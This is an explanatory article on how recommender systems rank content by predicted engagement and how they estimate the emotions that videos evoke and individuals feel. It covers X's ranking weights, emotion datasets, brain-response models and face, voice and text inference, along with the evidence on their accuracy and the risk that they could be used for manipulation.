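# Inferred emotional responses in recommender systems: how they work, how they can manipulate, and how they are governed

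## How a recommender ranks content, and the words for feelings

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicted scores. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next clip on a video app, the songs in an automatic playlist and the products on an online shop's front page. One of the earliest, Elaine Rich's Grundy of 1979, suggested books based on people's answers to questions about themselves. Today's systems use very few such questions and work mostly from records of engagement, meaning measurable behaviour towards content, such as watching, liking, replying and sharing.

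Some software predicts how a video will make its viewers feel. Other software estimates what a particular person is feeling from their face, voice, messages or pattern of taps. The big social feeds rank content by reactions that feelings help to produce, often without any variable that represents a feeling. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how ranking works and some care with the word "emotion", whose meaning psychologists have debated since William James asked in 1884 what an emotion is.

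### From a few thousand posts to the top of the screen

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The software cannot score every post each time someone opens the app, so it first selects a pool of candidates. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that a machine-learning model retrieves as promising for that user. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

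For every candidate, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, sharing it, following its author, muting the author or reporting it. X's model makes about sixty estimates per post, a few of which are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's ranking in April 2023 as based on ten types of predicted engagement. It also cites a report that TikTok's system made similar predictions in late 2021, covering watching time, likes and comments.

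Sixty numbers do not make an order, so the software boils them down to one. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score(user, post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | user, post)

Here *a* stands for each action in turn, P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this post, and wₐ is the weight the company has given that action. Documentation of X's code hosted on Mintlify gives the same formula, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

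Suppose a feed uses three actions to rank two posts, a neighbour's photograph of her garden and a rant about parking. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: contribution | Rant: probability | Rant: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Report | −100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
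| **Score** | | | **0.29** | | **0.55** |

The user is four times as likely to like the garden post and ten times as likely to report the rant, yet the rant still ranks first because of the weight on replies. If everything else stayed the same, the garden post would rank first once that weight dropped below 4.8. Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice is not neutral. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) points out that a feed with no explicit value system can still favour some values over others. A ten-to-one ratio of reply weight to like weight is plausible, since JOPR found the same ratio in X's August code. However, platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 version.

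X's August code gave a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that *this viewer* will report or like the post. The formula doesn't count the reports or likes a post has already collected, so the claim that went round, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. Reports are so rare that without a very large weight the prediction would never change the order.

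X then makes several adjustments to the total. According to JOPR, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and cuts an author's second post in the same batch to 62.5 per cent of its score so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. If the parking rant came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.55 to about 0.41, which is still higher than the garden post's score. The software then sorts the posts, keeps 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are there to replace any posts removed by a later check on what may appear.

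Then the app records what it showed and what the user did in response. The software uses recent actions when it next looks for candidate posts, so a change in what someone engages with can soon change the pool. The records have a slower effect when engineers retrain the prediction model on them, which moves its estimates towards what people did with similar posts. Because the logs cover only posts the system showed, they contain no evidence of whether the user would have enjoyed the others. X's code makes a small allowance for this by occasionally moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place.

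Every prediction on the documented list is about what a person does, not what they feel while doing it, so an angry reply and a friendly one count towards the same term.

### Emotion, mood and attitude

In everyday speech, "emotion" can mean a flash of anger, a gloomy week or a lifelong dislike of someone. The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed a narrower meaning in *What are emotions?* (2005). He defines an emotion as an episode in which a person evaluates an event as mattering to a major concern, and most of the systems of the body and mind change together in response. For example, a woman reads a headline about her employer closing its local office. She works out what it means for her, her heart speeds up, she has an urge to ring a colleague, her face changes, and she feels afraid. Scherer counts all five as components of the emotion and uses "feeling" only for the last. Changing so many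 systems at once is taxing, so emotions do not last long.

Moods, such as cheerfulness, listlessness or gloom, are more diffuse. They may arise without an apparent cause and can last for hours or even days. An attitude is a relatively enduring set of beliefs and inclinations towards a particular thing or person, and it needs no event to set it off. Scherer suggests classing love as an attitude because it is a long-term disposition that can produce emotions when the loved person appears.

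Scherer also separates utilitarian emotions, which help people deal with events in their own lives, from aesthetic emotions, such as awe or being moved by music. Aesthetic emotions can cause goose pimples and moist eyes, but they do not prepare anyone to fight or run. The distinction matters for recommenders because much of what they serve is entertainment. He rated each kind of state on a set of features, and some of his ratings follow, with an example of each state.

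| State | Link to an event | Intensity | Duration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian emotion | Very high | High | Low | Fear at the headline |
| Aesthetic emotion | High | Low to medium | Low | Being moved by a song |
| Mood | Low | Medium | High | A gloomy afternoon |
| Attitude | Very low | Medium | High | Disliking a politician |

These are one psychologist's judgements, not measurements. Scherer's text describes moods as low in intensity with little impact on behaviour, but his table rates their intensity as medium and their behavioural impact as high. The difference has some practical importance, because a good estimate of a listener's mood is more useful to a music service if moods strongly affect what people do. The typology is not generally accepted either. The entry on emotion in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports that many researchers want to distinguish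 emotions from moods but disagree about the criteria.

Still, the scheme has proved useful to engineers. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviewed 207 papers and used Scherer's categories to sort their systems into attitude-aware, emotion-aware, mood-aware and hybrid. Hasan and Bunescu note that every recommender deals with attitudes to some degree, since predicting whether someone will like an item is predicting an attitude. Predicting an emotion or a mood is different because the right answer can change within hours.

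Feelings can be described with coordinates as well as names. The psychologists James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett describe what they call core affect along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it makes a person. Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment pleasant and calm, anger unpleasant and activated, and gloom unpleasant and calm. Two numbers are well suited to a prediction model, and nobody has to decide whether a person is "irritated" or "annoyed". But this loses information. Fear and anger have similar coordinates, although a frightened person tends to back off and an angry one tends to come closer.

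### One sad clip, three different things to measure

The *expressed emotion* of a piece of content is the emotion that the content itself shows or voices, whether or not anyone watches it. In a film clip of a boy crying beside his father's hospital bed, the expressed emotion is the sadness in the boy's face and voice.

If a thousand people watched the clip and reported how it made them feel, 550 might say sad, 250 pleasantly moved, 150 nothing much, and 50 annoyed by its obvious attempt to move them. That distribution is the clip's *evoked emotion*. Evoked emotion is the emotion that content tends to cause in people who see it, stated as an average or a distribution over viewers. It is written P(e | clip), the probability of each emotion *e* given the clip, and does not refer to any particular viewer.

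An *individual emotional state* is what one person feels at one time. The thousand viewers might include a woman whose father died in March and who has to stop watching, and a film student who is counting the cuts. The 55 per cent figure describes the whole group, and it predicts how either of them will respond only if we assume they resemble the rest. To do better, a system needs data about the person, and any estimate of an individual emotional state made from such data is an *emotional inference*. It has the form P(e | clip, person, time). The boundary between emotional inference and evoked emotion becomes less clear once a prediction uses even a little information about the viewer.

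The woman may also have been low all day before the clip began. A camera trained on her face would pick up both her mood and her response to the film, with no simple way to separate them. Even a perfect reading of her face would not establish what she felt. Scherer says that observers can infer an emotional state from expression and physiology, but that no objective method can measure the subjective experience, and the only way to learn about it is to ask the person.

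Milli and colleagues did ask, and their results show why the distinction is worth the trouble. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users and had each user judge what emotions the author of a tweet was expressing and, separately, what emotions the tweet made the user feel. They then compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had put on top with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Authors in the ranked feed expressed more sadness, by 0.22 standard deviations. Readers felt more sadness too, but by only 0.09. Anyone who had measured the text alone and taken it for the readers' feelings would have got the direction right and the size badly wrong. (The figure for authors is itself a reader's impression, though labels from the language model GPT-4 gave a similar picture.)

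### Why anyone wants the estimate

The idea that computers should take account of feelings can be traced fairly clearly to Rosalind Picard's 1995 paper, *Affective Computing*, and her 1997 book of the same name. The title became the name of the field, which studies and builds systems that recognise, interpret, respond to or simulate human emotion. Affective recommenders are one branch of it.

Estimating users' feelings appeals to designers because engagement is a poor proxy for satisfaction. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. Twitter's experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they had been given, the ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations above the most recent ones, and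 ranked political tweets scored 0.18 below. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Bernstein similarly says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. A decent estimate of the feeling behind a reply could tell the two apart. Hasan and Bunescu also suggest gentler uses, such as recommending relaxing music after a stressful day. Critics worry that the same estimate also reveals how to influence a person's emotions. If the ranking sum included the predicted probability that a post will make a user anxious, a negative weight would rank such posts lower for her and a positive weight would rank them higher. If anxious people happen to scroll for longer, a weight tuned to increase time in the app could turn out positive without anyone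 having decided to frighten her.

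## Predicting what a video makes viewers feel

A platform can ask people how a large sample of clips makes them feel, then train a model to predict the answers for other clips, since it cannot ask a thousand people about every new one. The model uses only the video, with no information about the viewer, to estimate evoked emotion, P(e | clip). For the clip of the boy crying at his father's bedside, a good model would return roughly 55 per cent sad and 25 per cent pleasantly moved. The platform would need to run the model only once per video and could store the result with the video's title and length.

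In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) built the first collection of human answers large enough to train modern video models to predict viewers' feelings. The largest earlier collection they list had 5,153 videos. They thought recommenders could use these predictions to make up for some of the shortcomings of engagement as a proxy.

### Sixty thousand silent clips

The Video Cognitive Empathy dataset (VCE) contains 61,046 clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds each. The researchers searched for emotional material, using hashtags such as "sadvideos" and "closecall" and Reddit forums such as "aww" and "HadToHurt", so VCE has proportionally fewer dull clips than an ordinary feed. They also removed the sound so that stirring music would not obscure how feelings depend on what happens in a video.

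About 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, then watched the clips. For each clip, they picked one or more of 27 emotions to describe how it made them feel and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. Each clip received 13 sets of answers on average. The list of emotions came from the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who found in 2017 that the feelings people reported about some 2,000 clips fell into 27 categories. It includes joy, fear, awkwardness, craving and "empathic pain".

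Mazeika and colleagues kept the clips that divided their annotators, because they wanted models to predict the spread of responses as well as the commonest one. They measure the spread by treating a clip's answers as probabilities pₑ that add up to one and calculating

effective number of emotions = exp(−Σₑ pₑ ln pₑ)

If everyone felt sad at the hospital clip, the result would be 1. With the split of 55, 25, 15 and 5 per cent, it is about 3.0. That is a little under 4, the number of different responses, because few viewers were annoyed. Most VCE clips evoke a wide range of emotions by this measure.

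The researchers trained a model on 50,000 clips to produce 27 numbers for each clip, one for each emotion, adjusting it to reduce the total difference between its numbers and the annotators'. They then tested it on the other 11,046 clips, counting a prediction as correct if the model's highest-rated emotion was among the annotators' top three. They call this measure top-3 accuracy, although that term usually means that a model may make three guesses. A random guess would be correct three times in 27.

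| Method | How it works | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Picks any of the 27 emotions | 11.1% |
| CLIP | Matches images to emotion words, with no training on VCE | 28.4% |
| Always "amusement" | Ignores the clip | 35.7% |
| R(2+1)D | Older type of video network, first trained on 65 million Instagram videos | 65.6% |
| STAM | Newer type of network (a transformer) that takes a few frames per clip | 66.4% |
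| VideoMAE | Transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of videos | 68.9% |

The best model beat the always-amusement rule by 33 points, so it had clearly learned something about how videos make people feel. But the score is a weak test of what the dataset was for, because it is based on only one emotion per clip and ignores the proportions. A model could get full credit for the hospital clip by predicting that 95 per cent of viewers would be sad.

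The answer key is also rough. In one published example, 79 per cent of annotators reported amusement and 21 per cent surprise, and then awkwardness and romance tied at 14 per cent, which is about two people each. Thirteen annotators are too few to pin down a distribution. If a clip would sadden exactly half of all viewers, it would be no surprise to find five sad people in the sample, or eight, and the recorded figure would then be 38 or 62 per cent. (Anyone who chose amusement also had to choose a second emotion, because the researchers thought most internet videos are somewhat amusing. That will have added some half-hearted answers.)

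### Which of two clips is more pleasant

For a second dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), the team had people compare 26,670 of the same clips in pairs. People agree much more readily on which of two clips is more pleasant than on exactly what either makes them feel. Comparisons also capture differences that a "pleasant" or "unpleasant" label would miss, such as which of two frightening clips is more unpleasant.

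The model gives each clip *x* a single score, f(x). To train it on a pair of clips, *i* and *j*, the researchers turned the difference between the scores into a probability and compared it with the human verdict:

p = sigmoid(f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)))

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if people found clip *j* more pleasant and 0 if they preferred clip *i*. The second line is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the model scores a kitten at 2.0 and a wasps' nest at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that people prefer the kitten. The loss is 0.20 if they do and 1.70 if they prefer the wasps' nest, in which case training pushes the two scores towards each other. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The scores can therefore rank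 clips, but they have no zero point and cannot show whether viewers would find a particular clip pleasant.

The best model chose the more pleasant clip in 86.7 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. It put lists of three or four clips in entirely the right order 44.6 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. Much of this ability came from earlier training on Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human actions. Without that training, pairwise accuracy was 63.4 per cent, so learning to recognise actions apparently helps a model judge which clips are more pleasant.

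Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the emotion labels in VCE could predict the rankings in V2V. A simple statistical model that used human annotators' scores for all 27 emotions, but not the videos themselves, got 89.6 per cent of pairs right. With joy alone it got 51 per cent, barely better than chance. This is good evidence that pleasantness depends on a mixture of feelings, and it suggests that counting happy reactions is a poor way to measure wellbeing.

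All these figures depend on how the team chose the pairs. A large share were pairs that annotators had described very differently but that earlier models had trouble telling apart. Such pairs make human labels look especially informative and are unusually hard for a model. The figures of 89.6 and 86.7 per cent are therefore not a fair comparison between people's reports and a video model, and neither can be assumed to hold for two clips taken at random from a feed.

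### Whose feelings the labels record

VCE's annotators reported their own feelings, while V2V's were asked to pick the clip they thought *other workers* would find more pleasant, or the one they preferred themselves if they were unsure. Nine people judged each V2V pair, and the team kept it only if at least eight agreed. This produces clean training data but removes the pairs on which tastes divide. A model trained on the remaining pairs learns that people prefer kittens to wounds, but it learns much less about boxing, babies or political speeches, where a recommender would most need to know how responses differ.

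The annotators were also mostly American. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that responses to political videos can vary considerably between populations, and that culture and personality strongly influence emotional responses in general. They did not design the datasets to account for either. They warn against treating the annotations as accurate for an individual or across a broad range of cultures, and discourage using them in deployed products.

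They do not support using emotion-prediction datasets for addictive recommendation or persuasion, and they recognise that such predictions could make persuasive media more effective. They publish anyway because people need to know whether video models have this ability, and because the same ability could help to counteract addictive, engagement-based recommendation. They hope the net effect will be positive, and suggest monitoring the technology and considering regulation.

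The team says that the datasets are for academic research only, but it released its annotations and code under licences that generally permit commercial use, which weakens the warning. Advertisers have an obvious interest in this kind of prediction, and *GRACE* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) already describes a method for predicting the feelings that video advertisements evoke.

### Scores since 2022

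On VCE, specialised models have improved only a little. The model in *StimuVAR* (2024) reached 73.5 per cent. It uses six frames per clip and takes more of them around sudden bursts of movement, because evenly spaced frames can miss a brief event such as a fall or a crash. *StimuVAR* also tested eight general video language models that had no training on VCE. These scored between 21 and 39 per cent, and only one beat the always-amusement rule.

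Those were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) tested two large commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1, on the clips from Cowen and Keltner's study. Without special training, the models estimated how strongly each clip would evoke 34 emotions. The researchers correlated the 34 estimates for each clip with the viewers' answers, which tests much more of the distribution than top-3 accuracy does. The average correlation was 0.553 for Gemini and 0.538 for GPT-4.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4.1 was given only six still frames per clip. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

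Whether 0.55 is good depends on how well people predict one another. The same team had individual ratings from Japanese viewers for a second set of 550 clips, so it could split the viewers into two groups and compare them. The groups' ratings correlated at 0.313 per clip, and Gemini's correlated with the viewers' at 0.374. This doesn't show that Gemini predicts people's feelings better than other people do, because averaging removes noise and the two comparisons averaged different numbers of ratings. Each group's figure for an emotion was the average of only two ratings, while Gemini's ratings were compared with the average of four.

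Another comparison gave the opposite result. The researchers worked out which clips had similar emotional effects according to each group and according to Gemini. The two groups' similarity maps correlated at 0.859, but Gemini's correlated with the viewers' at only 0.558.

Gemini did well when one frame was enough to convey the feeling, such as needles in skin, swarming insects or kittens, but badly when the feeling depended on a story. When a player held up a hand for a high five and a teammate ignored him, viewers felt awkward, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. When a person on a sledge narrowly missed a car, viewers mostly reported relief, but Gemini predicted amusement. Its worst mistake was to rate a clip of a man kissing a pregnant woman and then shoving her against a wall as romantic and sexy. A feed that used this estimate to find heart-warming videos could recommend footage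 of an assault.

Models also misjudge how strongly people respond. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, found that the best vision-language models' ratings of still images correlated with people's ratings at above 0.75. But the models were weaker on arousal and consistently overestimated how intense the response would be. Overestimating intensity could be a serious error for a recommender, which may need to treat a mildly unsettling picture differently from a very upsetting one.

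Two tests from 2026 include things that VCE left out, and the first adds sound. In *PI-MLLM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 five-second "oddly satisfying" clips of actions such as slicing, pouring and brushing, and labelled each from the picture alone, the sound alone and both together. Satisfaction dominated the labels for the pictures, while the labels for the sounds shifted towards calmness. Their model identified the right emotion out of 27 for 43.2 per cent of clips, compared with 32.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic.

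AI models wrote the labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the final ones for picture and sound together, using written reports from two other models. Its score therefore partly measures how consistent it is with itself. However, five people checked 100 of the clips and agreed with the labels fairly well.

The other test is whether a model can follow how feelings change during a video. A 14-second clip can take a viewer from interest to surprise to horror, but VCE has only one set of answers for the whole clip. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides 15,087 VCE videos into stretches of about six seconds, each with one dominant feeling. Craving was often followed by satisfaction, and anxiety by fear. The best model named the right emotion for approximately the right stretch 28.6 per cent of the time. Here too a model chose the labels, although it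 started from the top three human answers for the whole clip.

The newer tests accept one answer instead of three, and the last one also requires the timing to be right, so the fall from 73.5 per cent to 43.2 and 28.6 does not mean that models are getting worse. These newer tests leave a gap in the evidence, because a model that agrees with another model's labels may share its errors. Two other recent benchmarks help address this gap. *E3mo-Bench* (2026) tests evoked and expressed emotion separately, and *ReactionBench* (2026) uses human reactions to video as its standard.

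### Predicting the brain's response

Some researchers predict viewers' brain activity instead of using questionnaires. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. A team at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, built a model called TRIBE that predicts fMRI signals from a video's pictures, sound and words. The first version won a 2025 competition for models that predict brain activity (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025, *TRIBE*).

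*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model built and tested with more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people. The researchers trained it on 25 people who had spent many hours in the scanner and tested it on the other 695. On the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation between a typical member's response and that average. The researchers could also tune the model to a particular person with up to an hour of that person's recordings, but its predictions were then no longer based on content alone.

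TRIBE v2 outputs a pattern of predicted brain activity, and nobody can directly identify an emotion from it. The researchers came closest to studying feelings when they gave the model sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain. Its predictions for the two differed in areas that included two brain regions known from real scans. This suggests that the model captures something about how people process language about suffering, but it does not show that the model can tell whether a viewer is suffering. d'Ascoli and colleagues also note that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not yet represent a person who acts.

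Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain activity can forecast what viewers do. They ran TRIBE on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, reduced its output to one number per second, the overall strength of the predicted response, and compared it with YouTube's graph of the moments people replay most. After they adjusted for the tendency of replays to cluster at certain points in a video, the correlation was 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.040. The predictions did not track views or likes either, but that was a weak test because every video in the sample was already popular.

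The pair trained a second model to predict replays from TRIBE's brain predictions, but it learned only the usual shape of a replay curve. It reached a correlation of 0.47, the same as they got by ignoring the brain predictions and using the average replay curve of the other videos.

The study used only 48 videos, so it cannot rule out a small effect. Replaying a moment is also a poor measure of feeling, since people replay things they missed. Earlier studies had some success in forecasting hit songs and crowdfunding results from measured rather than predicted brain activity. Sahu and Pandey suspect that a model trained to predict the typical response removes the variation that made those forecasts possible. Their test also left out a reward region deep in the brain that was important in the earlier work. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (2026) tested whether TRIBE v2's predictions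 help to identify memorable videos and reached a similarly negative conclusion.

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*. They showed a multimodal model three emotional videos at a time and had it pick the odd one out. From about seven million of these choices, they built a map of how similar the videos are. This map matched the brain activity of five viewers better than a map based on human emotion ratings did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that rating scales distort feelings by forcing them into ready-made words.

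That may be true, but the results have another possible explanation. The people whose ratings went into the human map never did the odd-one-out task; the researchers simulated their choices from the ratings. The model's advantage also appeared in visual and motion-processing areas of the brain, as well as in areas involved in emotion and social understanding. Videos of a shark and a whale produce similar activity in visual areas even if only one terrifies the viewer. A map with more visual detail could therefore match brain activity better without containing more information about how the viewer felt.

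## Reading one person's feelings from face, voice, text and behaviour

Training a model to estimate what an individual feels requires examples labelled with what each person actually felt, and there is no agreed way to get those labels.

Suppose the woman whose father died in March watches the hospital clip in front of a camera while wearing a fitness watch. Three strangers see the recording and label her "calm". The watch shows a racing pulse. She says she felt guilty about not visiting more often. The ground-truth problem is that a developer could use any of these as the label, and a model trained on the strangers' labels would be scored as correct for answering "calm". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces, points out that every measure of emotion depends on human judgement to some degree. Asking people can also fail,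 because they may not notice a feeling or be able to put it into words.

| Source | What the system records | Usual output | What usually counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Video or photographs | Probabilities for a few emotions | Observers' labels, or the emotion someone posed |
| Voice | Words, pitch, rhythm and stress | Valence and arousal, or an emotion word | Listeners' ratings |
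| Wearables | Pulse, movement, sweating | Arousal or stress | The wearer's report, or the task the wearer was doing |
| Written text | Words, sometimes with images | One or more emotion words | Readers' labels |
| Reaction buttons | A tap | The name of the button | The tap itself |
| Chats with AI assistants | Messages or speech over many turns | Whatever the developer asks for | Often nothing, since a general model can answer without special training |

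### Faces

When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, Microsoft offered developers software that took video of a face and returned a confidence score for each of several emotions. Microsoft's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions. The review calls this the common view and examines the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

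The largest analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected facial expression in 22 per cent of emotional events, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.31 on average. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they usually do something else.

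A camera has to work backwards from the face to the feeling, so it also matters how often people make the same face for other reasons. Most studies do not report this. Suppose someone is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22 per cent of them, which makes 11 angry scowls. If he also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 950 moments, because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes, that adds about 48. Software that reads every scowl as anger would be right less than one time in five. (Only the 22 per cent comes from research.)

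Smiles are also hard to read. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second gave the cheek-raising smile that psychologists had long taken as a sign of real happiness. All eight smiles in the first study came while the winner was interacting with other people. People from different cultures can also read the same expression differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Americans associate with fear as a threat.

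Barrett and colleagues conclude that these facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state. They think faces do carry meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation.

A model can do well on posed photographs and badly on webcam video, because people make the expected face more consistently when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that even their expressions were moderately reliable and specific for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

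Psychologists still disagree about how to describe the evidence. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, put the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its full expected face at 0.13, or 0.23 if partial expressions count. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and objects that the main analysis left out studies that compare the same person at different times.

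Both sides have a case. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable result for a theory of emotion, but it means that one measure accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other, which is too little to reliably infer what a particular person feels. The objection about missing studies may matter more for recommenders, since a phone that records the same face every day could learn its owner's habits.

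Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) offer a different kind of reply in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, based on a much larger experiment. Some of them work at Google or at Hume AI, which sells software for measuring emotional expression. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos and had viewers report their feelings. Their model's predictions of how the *average* viewer felt, each made from a single recording, correlated with the reports at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. They estimate that averaging the faces of enough viewers raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80.

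The emotion a clip evokes can therefore be inferred well from many viewers' faces but poorly from one. This is partly because people feel different things about the same clip. About 70 per cent of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain was particular to the individual. Cowen and colleagues could not say how accurately a face reveals its owner's feelings, because they did not know how consistent people's reports were. They had also told participants to use their faces expressively, so someone scrolling alone would probably be harder to read.

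A model trained on American faces was useless in Japan, with a correlation of 0.01. When the researchers adjusted for differences in how strongly people in each country move their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. This supports their view that expressions have similar meanings in both countries, but it also means software can fail completely if its developers don't know whose faces they are measuring.

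### Voices and bodies

Models that infer emotion from voice usually learn from listeners' ratings of recordings. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether such models can predict the feelings that speakers report. They trained speech and text models on listeners' ratings of podcast clips, then tested them on 273 monologues, each about two minutes long, whose speakers had rated their own feelings right after talking.

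They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here *x* is the predictions, *y* is the speakers' ratings, ρ is the ordinary correlation between them, and σ and μ are each set's standard deviation and mean. A score of 1 means the two match exactly, and 0 means they do not agree at all. Unlike ρ, the score falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

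The speech model's predictions of arousal agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings of these monologues (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). Valence was easier to predict, with most models scoring between 0.26 and 0.34. Human listeners' ratings agreed with the speakers' at only −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so even a model that imitated listeners perfectly would have predicted the speakers' feelings poorly.

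The models did far better when people talked about something important to them. On the monologues rated most personally significant, the language model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.8 for valence, while scores for the least significant ones were near zero. The same model also rated the monologues' significance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings, so the exact figure needs confirming. The pattern still makes sense, because someone describing a bereavement, for example, is likely to say how they feel.

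Spotify applied for a patent on analysing voices in February 2018 and received it in January 2021. The patent, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021), describes a system that takes in a voice along with its background noise and uses speech recognition to extract the words. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* that the system could also estimate the speaker's emotional state, gender, age or accent and use them to recommend content. The emotional labels are happy, sad, angry and neutral, and the cues include intonation, stress and rhythm, according to Loudwire's *Spotify Has New Patent to Listen to Your Daily Speech*.

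The patent is good evidence that Spotify had considered the idea by 2018, but it is no evidence that the app has ever used it. A patent gives a company the right to stop others from using an invention, and companies patent many things they never build. Loudwire nevertheless wrote as though Spotify would soon be listening to its users.

Wearables avoid the problem of people hiding their feelings, since few can control their pulse at will. A watch can record heart rate and movement, and some devices also measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating. These signals track arousal much better than valence, so a horror film, a last-minute goal and a flight of stairs may produce similar readings. The ground-truth problem also remains. A researcher who gives someone an electric shock and labels the racing heart "fear" is assuming that the person felt mainly fear rather than annoyance.

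### Posts and reaction buttons

Reading emotions from text requires no camera or sensor, and it falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers only biometric data. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

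| Who labelled the posts | Share of the authors' labels they found | Share of their own labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 38% |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 29% | 38% |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 24% | 36% |

These are averages across the emotions. The models scored better overall because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked, but their labels were no more likely to be correct than those of people similar to the author. Giving the models the authors' demographic details helped only slightly. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

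Li and colleagues treat the labels people gave their own posts as the truth about what those people privately felt. But they had asked people which emotions they believed each post *expressed*, sometimes months after they had written it. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photograph during a miserable week could honestly have marked "joy". The study therefore measures how well readers identify what a person meant to convey, and identifying what the person felt is probably harder.

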